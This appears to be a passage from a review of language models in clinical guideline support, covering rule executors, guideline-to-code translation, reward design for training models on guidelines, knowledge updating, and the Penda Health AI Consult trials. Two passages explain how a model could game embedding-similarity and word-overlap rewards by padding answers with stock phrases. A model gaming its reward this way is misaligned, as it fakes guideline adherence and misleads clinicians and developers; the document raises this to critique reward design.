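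Suppose her record also contains an eGFR of 38 from a hospital stay two years ago, when she was severely dehydrated, and the model enters that one. The executor stops at line 5 and she loses her first-choice drug, even though the rules are right and the software has applied them correctly. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a woman's eGFR is now 38 and the model enters an old result of 52, the executor stops at line 4 and permits a drug that she should not normally have. The log then shows "52 is at least 45", which is true and may reassure a doctor who does not check the date of the test.

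Lu and colleagues measured how much the quality of the input matters by giving the same executor worse information. With Qwen2.5-7B and English lung cancer records, the executor's choice agreed with the clinician's in 67.0% of cases when the model supplied structured fields, but in only 24.7% when the executor worked from a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the cancer stage.

Staging itself remained mostly wrong. Doctors stage lung cancer using three categories: T for the size and local spread of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. MedDEx's model extracts the findings and a calculator applies the official staging rules. MedDEx got all three categories right in 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language, compared with at most 3.4% when the model was prompted directly. In the English test with Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got T right in 52% of cases,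 N in 71% and M in 67%, but all three in 27%. The calculator always gives the same result for the same findings, so the errors must come from the findings it received or from details its rules leave out.

A wrong stage does not always lead to a wrong treatment. When Lu and colleagues removed the calculator, the share of fully correct stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the clinicians' treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points. Several stages often lead to the same treatment, much as an eGFR of 52 and one of 70 both lead to line 4. Errors near a threshold matter most, and an average score is a poor measure of them.

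Rules do make such errors easier to trace. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier system, LCAgent, recorded a cancerous lymph node as clear. A reviewer can find and correct that entry, which is much harder when a model goes from the record to a treatment plan in one step. For the same reason, each field should include its source sentence and date. The executor could then reject an eGFR that is too old, and the doctor could quickly check the rest.

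### Vague wording

Much of the content of guidelines cannot become a rule without further decisions. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used models to translate flowcharts for five NHS cancer pathways into CQL. The official compiler accepted every file, but successful compilation shows only that the grammar is right. Even the best of three set-ups could fully express only 89 of the 182 boxes in the flowcharts.

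Across the three set-ups, the system logged 544 problems, many of them presumably duplicates. About 79% concerned ambiguous wording. For example, one box in the lung pathway reads "high risk of lung cancer" without defining "high". Others depended on colour, with red boxes marking deadlines at day 28 and day 49 but no written rule explaining this. The system also found a contradictory test threshold in the bowel cancer pathway, which a team at NHS England had found independently. Translating guidelines into rules is therefore a useful way to proofread them, even if nobody runs the rules.

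When PathWISE cannot express a box at all, it sets the box to "false" and flags it for review. This keeps the file valid but blocks every path through that box, because a patient can follow a path only if every condition along it is true. In a test with 25 invented patients, 18 reached the expected outcome. The other seven led to requests for a clinician to look at the unresolved conditions, which is acceptable as long as someone reads the requests.

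Replacing a vague phrase with a number would make the software run more smoothly, but whoever picks the number is making medical policy. In line 5 of the cystitis list, a programmer could define "probably resist" as a resistance rate above 20%, a figure that is not in NICE's table. It is safer for the executor to stop there and ask the doctor. Some systems drop such recommendations instead. *MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into small programs to train a model on them, discards anything that does not fit a condition-and-action form.

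Guideline panels could prevent part of the problem by writing more clearly and consistently. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* describes a checklist to help them do this, so that the people who turn guidelines into flowcharts and then code have less to guess.

### Missing data

Records often lack a fact that a rule needs. In the logic language that Gupta and colleagues used, any fact missing from the program counts as false. Their rule containing the condition "not have jaundice" would therefore apply to a patient whose doctor never recorded whether she had jaundice. In the cystitis list, a patient would likewise pass line 2 if nobody had asked her about earlier reactions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want clinicians to make sure the system distinguishes absent conditions from unknown ones.

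If a field can be "unknown", the rules must also specify how to handle that value. MedDEx accepts "unknown" for some fields, including whether a lung tumour has a mutation that targeted drugs can treat. Its published rules first check whether a patient with metastatic cancer has such a mutation, and the last rule assigns all remaining patients to the scenario for those without one. Read literally, that includes patients who have never been tested. Lu and colleagues note that their results depend on default settings for missing values and that they did not evaluate stricter checks.

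When a field is blank, the executor should run the rules with each possible value and ask the doctor only if the result changes. It would be unusable if it stopped for every blank field. If the cystitis patient has already had a serious reaction to nitrofurantoin, her missing eGFR doesn't affect the result, so the software need not ask for it. If she has not, the result could be anything from line 4 to line 6, so the software should ask.

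### Upkeep and approval

Updating a rule to match a revised guideline may take more than changing a number. When the MHRA relaxed the kidney limit for nitrofurantoin, it lowered the threshold from 60 to 45 and replaced creatinine clearance with a different measure of kidney function. A maintainer who changed only the number would have produced a rule that matched neither version of the guideline. The rule needed a different field, and the model or database query that fills the field had to change too.

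Arden modules have a section that records their title, author and version, as *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* shows. Other tools reduce the work of adapting rules to each hospital. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of 26 studies on turning guidelines into computable form, describes one that automatically writes the database queries linking a guideline's data items to a hospital's records.

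After a guideline is revised, it takes less work to have the language model translate only the changed recommendations into rules, and then rerun the old test patients on the full set of rules, than to translate the whole guideline again. The model may word an unchanged recommendation differently the second time, and then somebody has to check every rule again.

Someone also has to approve the rules before a hospital uses them. Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021) worked on recommendations from the World Health Organization and conclude in *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* that clinical validation must come first. Lu and colleagues had two AI coding assistants write MedDEx's rules. They then reviewed the code themselves, but say this was not independent clinical validation.

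No profession is well placed to approve the rules alone. Most doctors cannot read CQL, and a programmer may not realise that a missing "urgent" could delay a cancer diagnosis by weeks. Clinicians can check a rule without reading CQL if they see the guideline's sentence beside a plain-English version of the rule, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' study. The three reviewers in that study still sometimes disagreed about whether a rule was faithful to the guideline (kappa was 0.72), so approval by one reviewer is a weak safeguard.

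Clinicians can also approve the expected answers for test patients instead of the code. For the nitrofurantoin list, they would write down what should happen to patients with an eGFR of 29, 30, 44, 44.6 and 45, and to a patient with no eGFR result. The hospital would not release the rules until the software gave those answers. A test patient aged exactly 60 would have exposed the mistake in the worked example on weight loss. But such tests cover one guideline at a time, and two sets of approved rules can still contradict each other in a patient with two diseases. Xie and Du built their solver for this problem.

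## Training models on guidelines

Developers can train a model on a guideline by adjusting its parameters until it tends to follow the guideline's logic. The trained model can then answer from the patient's details alone, whereas retrieval systems and rule executors need the guideline, as text or as code, every time a doctor asks a question.

### Three kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Each example pairs a question with a good answer based on a guideline, and training makes every token of that answer more likely. For the cystitis patient, the answer might be to rule out pregnancy and a kidney infection, note the eGFR of 52 and then prescribe nitrofurantoin. The model also learns any mistakes in the examples.

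Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers. Suppose two replies both prescribe nitrofurantoin but only one checks the eGFR. A clinician, or another model with the guideline in its prompt, marks that reply as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. This choice is based on the guideline, but a reviewer may also choose out of habit or because one reply is longer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists several medical models trained this way, including MedFound, which its developers tuned to experts' preferences.

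In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same question and software scores each one. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward R with the rest of its group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. A guideline can supply the correct final answer or the pathway for a process reward, which also scores the model's steps. Many developers start with imitation so that the model produces sensible answers, then switch to reinforcement learning.

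Training a model on the guideline documents themselves would be simpler, but it can make the model worse. *MedGuideX* reports that fine-tuning a small model on raw guideline text lowered its average accuracy on four medical tests from 53.3% to 48.5%. Learning to continue a guideline's text apparently does little to teach a model how to apply the guideline to a patient.

### MedGuideX

MedGuideX instead turned guidelines into programs that generate training cases. Its developers kept 841 American documents out of 37,970 after removing incomplete texts and duplicates. Language models extracted 4,750 possible recommendations and converted the 3,796 usable ones into decision trees. The 2,800 trees that passed a model's checks yielded 2,793 working Python programs. Like a rule executor, each program takes a patient's details and returns the recommendation, but it runs only during training.

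All these checks were automated, which is a weakness because clinicians found many faults in Gupta and colleagues' model-written rules. A program that encodes its guideline incorrectly will consistently produce wrong training cases.

To make an ordinary case, the developers chose a patient's details, ran the program and recorded its output. A language model then wrote out the program's path through the tree as reasoning. The developers made sure the cases covered every condition in each tree and that "no action" answers did not dominate. The process produced 4,963 questions.

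In another 5,028 questions, the model must work out what would happen if one fact changed. For example, the program might permit nitrofurantoin "with caution" for a woman whose bacteria resist several drugs. The question leaves out her eGFR, and the model must say what the advice would be if the bacteria were not resistant. Only an eGFR of at least 30 but below 45 leads to "with caution", so the model can infer that hers is in that range and that, without the resistance, she should normally have a different drug. The developers discarded 788 scenarios in which the change made no difference.

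They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on both kinds of question, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the ordinary ones. An answer earned 1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong and −1 if it broke the required format. They did not score the steps at this stage.

| Method, with Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3% |
| Fine-tuning on raw guideline text | 48.5% |
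| Guideline retrieval | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a model judging agreement with guidelines | 56.2% |
| MedGuideX | 58.8% |

The paper emphasises a gain of 10.28%, which is relative and amounts to 5.5 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 65.3% on the same tests. More importantly, none of the tests measures adherence to guidelines, since one consists of examination questions and the other three require a diagnosis. The results suggest that training with guideline logic makes a small model somewhat better at diagnosis, but they do not show that the model would follow guidelines, for example by checking an eGFR before recommending nitrofurantoin.

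The gains were also uneven, at 8.7 and 6.9 points on two tests and 3.6 and 3.0 on the others. The developers had used the two tests with the larger gains to choose their training recipe and the final version of the model, so the smaller gains are more reliable. On the test with the largest gain, training corrected 133 wrong diagnoses but made 55 right ones wrong.

Two physicians compared the reasoning of MedGuideX and GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, they preferred MedGuideX's reasoning in 77% of judgements, mainly because it was more complete and closer to the facts of the case.

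### Rewarding the reasons for a scan

The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for choosing medical scans, covering 257 topics. For each situation, an expert panel rates a scan as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate", and explains why. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) used these explanations to reward a model's reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 70% of about 1,800 rated situations from 30 topics and tested it on the rest.

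The rewards had up to three parts: one for the right rating, one for the required format and one for reasoning that resembled the panel's. Tziakouri and Menolascina tried two ways of scoring the reasoning. One used a small language model as a judge. The other used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning:

R = C × (1/N) × Σ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, rⱼ), summed over the N expert reasons

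C is 1 if the rating is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each reason gᵢ from the expert panel, the software finds the most similar sentence rⱼ in the model's answer, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the panel gave two reasons and the best matches score 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is their average, 0.7, for a correct rating and 0 for a wrong one.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three ratings, so a model cannot do well by always choosing "usually not appropriate", the correct answer in about 64% of cases.

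| Model | Test cases from the 30 topics | Four new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for answer and format | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| The same, with research abstracts in the prompt | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| The same, with reasoning scored by a language model | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| The same, with reasoning scored by embeddings | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the ratings alone | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without this training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

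The paper reports an 18-point improvement for the embedding method, but 12 of those points came from adding the abstracts and 6 from rewarding the reasoning. The two ways of scoring the reasoning did not differ significantly, and the embedding method took less time to train.

Tziakouri and Menolascina conclude that their reasoning-trained models handle new topics better than the fine-tuned one. Their macro F1 was higher, but the fine-tuned model did slightly better when ratings were weighted by how common they were, scoring 65.1% against 63.6% and 63.3% for the reasoning-trained models. The much larger untrained model had the best macro F1 on the new topics. Because the study tested only four new topics, it offers little evidence that a model learns a way of reasoning that carries over to other guidelines.

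The embedding reward can also be gamed. It counts only the best match for each expert reason, so an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it. A model could score higher by listing every consideration that ever appears in the criteria, including irrelevant ones.

### GUIDER

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) identifies two problems with rewarding a model for following a guideline's pathway.

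They use the term "path multiplicity" for the problem that several pathways can be valid for the same patient. One doctor might check the cystitis patient's kidney function before local resistance, and another might do the reverse. In the paper's own example, NICE and the Brazilian Society of Cardiology follow different steps to the same advice on a blood test for chest pain. A reward that compares the model with a single reference pathway penalises it for following another valid one.

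The other problem, the path–answer gap, is that a valid pathway may end before it reaches the answer. For the cystitis patient, the pathway might end with "eGFR is 45 or more, so nitrofurantoin is an option". If the question is how many days she should take it, a model could get every step right and still answer seven instead of the correct three.

Their method, GUIDER, uses one model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. As the "controller", the model learns by imitation to write the reference pathway. As the "policy", it answers the question. Each training case goes through four steps:

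1. The controller writes several candidate pathways.
2. Software gives each candidate m a coverage score, sₘ, based on the share of the reference pathway's steps that it contains.
3. The policy, which does not have the candidates in its prompt, writes several attempts, each with its own pathway and final answer.
4. Software measures the word overlap, Jₘ, between an attempt's pathway and each candidate. This is the number of different words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.

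The process reward combines these scores:

wₘ = exp(sₘ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

R_proc = Σ wₘ × sₘ × Jₘ

The weights wₘ add up to 1 and favour candidates with high coverage. A lower temperature, τ, makes them favour the best candidate more strongly. The total reward is

R = R_ans + λ × R_ans × R_proc

R_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight given to the pathway. R_ans multiplies the process reward, so only correct answers receive it.

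Suppose two candidates have coverage scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and an attempt's word overlap with them is 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.649) = 0.62 and 0.38. The process reward is 0.62 × 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.41. If λ is 0.5, the total reward is about 1.21 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bhatt and Zitnik used four candidates, a temperature of 0.2 and a λ of 0.2, so the pathway counts for less. At that temperature and λ, a correct answer with the same two candidates would receive about 1.11.

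A small λ limits the pathway's influence less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If two of four attempts are right and get a reward of 1 each, the right attempts have an A of +1 and the wrong ones have an A of −1. If all four are right and get 1.12, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.08, the best has an A of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4. So once the model usually gets a question right, small differences in wording drive its training on that question.

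GUIDER also only partly solves the problem of multiple pathways. A candidate's coverage depends on how well it matches one reference pathway, so a valid alternative that shares no steps with the reference has a coverage of 0 and adds nothing to the reward. The method mostly rewards variations of the reference pathway. Still, sampling several candidates helped, raising accuracy from 77.1% with one candidate to 82.5% with four.

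### What GUIDER achieved

Bhatt and Zitnik trained the model mainly on MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice test built from cancer decision trees, and tested it on questions they had held back. GPT-5.4 graded adherence by comparing the model's written pathway with the reference.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
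| Imitating answers, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating pathways and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitating both, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adherence stayed low when models were trained on answers alone, and models trained to imitate pathways were 14 points less accurate than those trained to imitate answers. GUIDER had the highest accuracy and adherence. Its accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of MRPO, which penalises invalid reasoning steps, and its adherence was 3.1 points higher than that of CRPO, which rewards accuracy, faithfulness and completeness. It also outperformed both methods when Bhatt and Zitnik repeated the comparison with Gemma4-12B.

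GUIDER also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence. But Qwen3-14B beat GPT-5.6 Sol on accuracy after being trained only to imitate MedGUIDE's answers, so GUIDER's lead largely reflects practice on the same kind of question. Bhatt and Zitnik did not compare GUIDER with a model given the guideline in its prompt, the alternative a hospital would most likely consider.

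They then tested GUIDER on three benchmarks not used in its training. AMEGA-LLM uses open-ended clinical scenarios, RealMedQA contains questions that NICE recommendations answer, and CancerGUIDE tests the choice of lung cancer treatments.

| Model | AMEGA-LLM (out of 50) | RealMedQA (out of 5) | CancerGUIDE (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 17.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MRPO | 21.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
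| GUIDER | 22.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

GUIDER improved on the untrained model on every test, but its lead over MRPO is about the same size as the variation between training runs. The largest relative gain was on CancerGUIDE, which covers lung cancer, a subject also in MedGUIDE. On the NICE questions, a score of 2 means an answer is only weakly related to the recommendation and lacks important parts. Training on American cancer pathways teaches a model little about what NICE recommends for other conditions.

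### What word overlap misses

Before GUIDER's software compares two pathways, it removes common words and anything of one or two characters. That deletes "no", and it deletes two-digit numbers. Consider these two pathways for cystitis:

- No signs of kidney infection. eGFR 45 or more.
- Signs of kidney infection. eGFR 30 or more.

After the deletions, both contain the same words, so their overlap is a perfect 1.0, although one permits nitrofurantoin and the other should lead to different care. The same step removes cancer stage labels such as T1, N2 and M0. "Pyelonephritis excluded, renal function adequate" means much the same as the correct pathway but scores 0 because it shares no words with it. The order of the steps doesn't affect the score either.

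Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent wording, and suggest matching by meaning. Embeddings would recognise synonyms, but Tziakouri and Menolascina warn that their embedding and language-model scores may overlook logical errors.

A model could also exploit the overlap score. Phrases such as "performance status" and "prior systemic therapy" probably appear in many cancer pathways, so a model could raise its average reward by writing them in every answer. Each unmatched word lowers the overlap, which discourages long padding, but a short list of stock phrases could still increase the reward. Requiring a correct answer would not prevent this, because some MedGUIDE questions contain hints that would let a model pick the right option and then attach a pathway made of familiar phrases.

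The adherence scores are some evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. GPT-5.4 graded the pathways with instructions to judge meaning and order and to give no credit for generic statements, and the grades rose. But it compared each pathway with the single reference, which puts valid alternatives at a disadvantage, and no clinician checked the grades.

A program can check reasoning more strictly than a similarity score can. For questions with a hidden fact, MedGuideX describes a reward that requires the model to state the hidden value. The guideline program is then run with that value to see whether it reproduces the original advice. A model that confused 30 with 45 would fail this check. However, reinforcement learning on the ordinary questions gave the best results in the paper's comparison, so the final model was trained without this reward.

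### Knowledge with a date

A trained model does not need a document search, which might return the wrong passage. Its prompts stay short, and it can run in a clinic that has no guideline collection. The main drawback is that its knowledge stops at the date of its training material, and its answers do not show that date. GUIDER's written pathway helps a doctor follow the reasoning, but the doctor still has to find the guideline to verify that reasoning.

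GUIDER shows how quickly training data can go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts compare parts of MedGUIDE with current cancer guidelines. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the answers still agreed with the latest edition. For non-small-cell lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year, only 43.8% did. A model trained on these questions learns many outdated answers, and a high score on the questions partly reflects how well it has learned those answers.

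General models also rely on outdated medical knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found this in all eight models it tested on 512 questions where medical consensus had changed.

Developers can retrain a model on guideline changes. Huang and colleagues first asked Qwen3-4B whether it agreed with current cancer recommendations, then turned the ones it rejected into training questions in four formats. The most effective format was the extended matching question, in which several short cases share one list of possible answers, including outdated ones. They tested the model on staging 1,992 real cancer cases by current rules, and on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations used to measure more general medical ability.

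| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging accuracy | General score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, fill-in-the-blank questions | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

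Fine-tuning improved staging and left general ability roughly intact, but the updated model still got about 35% of the stages wrong. Knowledge editing is meant to change particular facts without retraining the model on everything else. Both editing methods cut the general score by more than half, and AlphaEdit hardly improved staging. A developer who tested only the updated facts would have missed this damage. Retrieval also lowered the general score, perhaps because cancer passages interfered with the model's answers in unrelated conversations. These results come from one small model and one branch of medicine, so they don't settle how the methods rank, but they are a reason to test general ability after every update.

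Other researchers are trying to improve editing. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests whether an edited fact carries over to unfamiliar cases, and reports that its own method improves results by up to 11.3%. *MedREK* (2025) retrieves the relevant edit for each question, which brings editing closer to retrieval.

Training a model on a new recommendation does not necessarily remove the old one. Huang and colleagues built every training question around a current recommendation, so their method has no obvious way to handle advice that a panel withdraws without replacing. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,709 guideline changes, of which 75 were such withdrawals.

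Instead of changing the model's parameters, a hospital could put the new guideline text in the prompt, but this also works less well when advice is replaced outright. When Zeng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, 94.5% of its answers about replaced advice reflected the change, but only 41.1% included all of the new advice.

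## Applying a hospital's own rules and checking the system in use

Training on published guidelines cannot teach a model which form of nitrofurantoin a particular hospital stocks, or which antibiotics its junior doctors may order without a specialist's approval. The hospital has to supply those rules itself. It also has to decide what happens when its rules conflict with a national guideline or the law, and keep checking the system after the model, the policy or the stock changes.

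### How local rules enter the system

Drug lists are the easiest to apply because a formulary is a table in the pharmacy's database, so ordinary software can check each drug the model suggests against it. At OUH, the software would offer 50 mg of nitrofurantoin four times a day in place of the modified-release form. An order set works best as a fixed bundle that the model selects by name, because a model that writes out the orders one by one may leave one out. Software can find an empty field in a note template but can't tell whether the text in a completed one is true.

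Antibiotic policies depend on local resistance. If a hospital's laboratory tested 1,000 samples of *E. coli* from urine last year and 300 resisted trimethoprim, the resistance rate is 30%, and the hospital may move trimethoprim down its list of recommended antibiotics. This rate may overstate resistance in a woman with her first cystitis, because doctors tend to send samples from patients whose first treatment failed. Resistance rates change every year, so they belong in a dated table that the software can read.

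Software outside the model should enforce escalation rules and limits on who may order what. If the cystitis patient develops a fever and flank pain, a fixed rule should send her case to a clinician, even if the model's draft is reassuring. Permission to order a restricted antibiotic should depend on the user's login, because the model cannot verify a user's claim to be the consultant.

Rules that need more judgement usually go into the prompt. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, does this with AI Consult, which checks the work of its clinical officers. These officers treat patients after three years of study and an internship. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the prompt contains information about Penda, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and worked examples of minor and serious problems.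 A hospital with a long policy can use retrieval instead. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, built such a system on the antibiotic guide of the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. A model can ignore text supplied either way, so the checks on drugs and permissions must still run separately.

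### Which rule comes first

A local policy normally chooses among options that the law, the drug's labelling and the national guideline already permit. Software can apply the four levels in that order:

| Level | Example for cystitis | If the model's suggestion conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Only an authorised prescriber may sign the prescription | Block it |
| Drug labelling | In the UK, nitrofurantoin is contraindicated for most patients with an eGFR below 45 | Stop and ask the prescriber for a reason |
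| National guideline | NICE recommends three days for a non-pregnant woman | Show the difference and ask for a reason |
| Local policy | OUH uses 50 mg four times a day | Offer the local equivalent |

Only the top level is absolute, since doctors in Britain and the United States may lawfully prescribe a drug outside its labelling. If the software treated the American label as absolute, it would block the drug for an American woman with the same kidney function as the cystitis patient, even though NICE allows it, because the label keeps the older, stricter kidney limit. Which limit is better for her is a clinical question, but the hospital should settle it once, in a dated policy with reasons, so that every doctor doesn't have to type the same override.

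The same applies when a hospital departs from a national guideline because of local antibiotic resistance. Its antibiotic committee should record the decision and its review date, and individual doctors should not have to justify following their hospital's policy.

A doctor who departs from a rule for one patient should record that decision separately. For the woman with an eGFR of 41, for whom every alternative was unsuitable or out of stock, the record should identify the rule and its version, the eGFR and its date, the doctor's reasons, and who made the decision and when. A menu with "clinical judgement" as its only option would be quicker, but later readers couldn't learn from it why the doctor overrode the rule. Some reasons are temporary, so the software shouldn't apply the old override to her next infection if fosfomycin is back in stock.

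### Owners, versions and test cases

Each rule needs a named owner, such as the antibiotic pharmacist for the cystitis policy. The owner updates the rule when NICE revises its table, and investigates complaints from doctors that the software is blocking a drug it should allow. Without an owner, a rule can keep running for years after the person who wrote it has left. A second person should approve each change to catch the owner's mistakes.

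The hospital can work out why the system gave a particular answer if it records dated versions of everything that affects the answer, including the rules, the prompt, the document collection and the model. In their randomised trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues specified the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes the model's choice of words less random, and kept the prompt under version control. The hospital can't tell from version numbers whether the supplier has changed the model without renaming it, or whether a rule has been wrong from the start.

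The hospital should rerun its test cases after any change to the model or the policy. The cystitis set needs cases for patients near each eGFR limit and for house rules, such as a request for a product the hospital doesn't stock. One run of each case is enough for a rule executor but not for a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If a model omits the kidney check in 5% of attempts, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%.

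Testing a model on old patient records can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in invented test cases, without putting anyone at risk. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bucharest, compared a model's choices with what clinicians had prescribed for the same patients. The comparison used auditable rules on antibiotic use, such as avoiding unnecessary broad-spectrum drugs.

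Some faults are in the software around the model and appear only when people use it. During testing, Penda's staff found that acknowledging one serious alert could make AI Consult check a half-written note, which produced another alert, and so on. The engineers changed what triggered the check.

### Checks before display

The last automatic check runs on the finished answer before the doctor sees it. It can confirm that every code exists, the drug is on the formulary, the dose is within range and the record contains a recent eGFR. It still misses errors such as an overlooked note about an earlier drug reaction.

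The hospital also has to decide how forcefully the software should react. AI Consult runs each time a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinical officer may ignore the yellow bell but must acknowledge the red alert before continuing.

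Penda set these thresholds by trial and error. Missing vital signs always led to a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too. Korom and colleagues say the requests for more history were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the clinics' documentation too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A threshold has to catch real omissions without producing so many alerts that clinicians begin to ignore them. Where to set it is a matter of local policy, and someone should be responsible for it, just as for the drug list.

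### Reviewers who approve too readily

A clinician can catch problems that are not in the data, such as a drug reaction the patient mentions only when asked. But the clinician may also approve whatever appears on the screen, and approval rates barely reveal this. If a model makes a mistake in two of 100 drafts, a perfect reviewer approves 98 and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100. A hospital learns more by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them, as when testing software against the FDA's criterion 4, provided a safeguard keeps the errors from reaching patients. Review times are a cruder measure, but they can reveal approvals made too quickly for a proper check, such as three seconds for a complicated treatment plan.

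Utah may define in law what counts as meaningful review of AI output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approving 50 prescriptions with one click would presumably not qualify. A hospital could audit its reviews against this definition, though the definition can't ensure that reviewers pay attention.

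### Logs and incident reports

A log should contain the model's input and output, all the version numbers, any alerts, and what the clinician did next. Its main use is to find patterns. If doctors override the same kidney rule 40 times in a month, either the rule is wrong for their patients or the software is reading the wrong eGFR. Logs are much worse at showing omissions, because a visit where the software failed to raise an alert looks the same as one where no alert was needed.

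Incident reports can fill some of those gaps, but only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the software. A woman whose infection returns may go to another clinic, and her first doctor may never hear about it. In the AI Consult trial, researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits, which most hospitals don't do routinely. The trial team also found that a mistake in the record system's settings had given some clinical officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Ordinary use might not have exposed this mistake. The team recorded 45 violations of the trial protocol and corrected the settings.

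### What happened at Penda

Penda used explicit rules before it used a language model. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees for some common conditions to its record system. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, although other quality programmes were running at the same time. The decision trees worked well but covered too few of the problems patients brought in.

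The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team found no unsafe responses in an audit of 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically.

Korom and colleagues, most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave this version to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians checked the visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

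The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which Bergamaschi and colleagues cite, ran from April to July 2025 with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom were randomly assigned the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients.

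Those raw figures can mislead because some clinics had nearly all their patients in one group. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

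A 14-day outcome can also miss benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said that on any other day she would have sent the child home, and he might well have seemed fine for the next two weeks.

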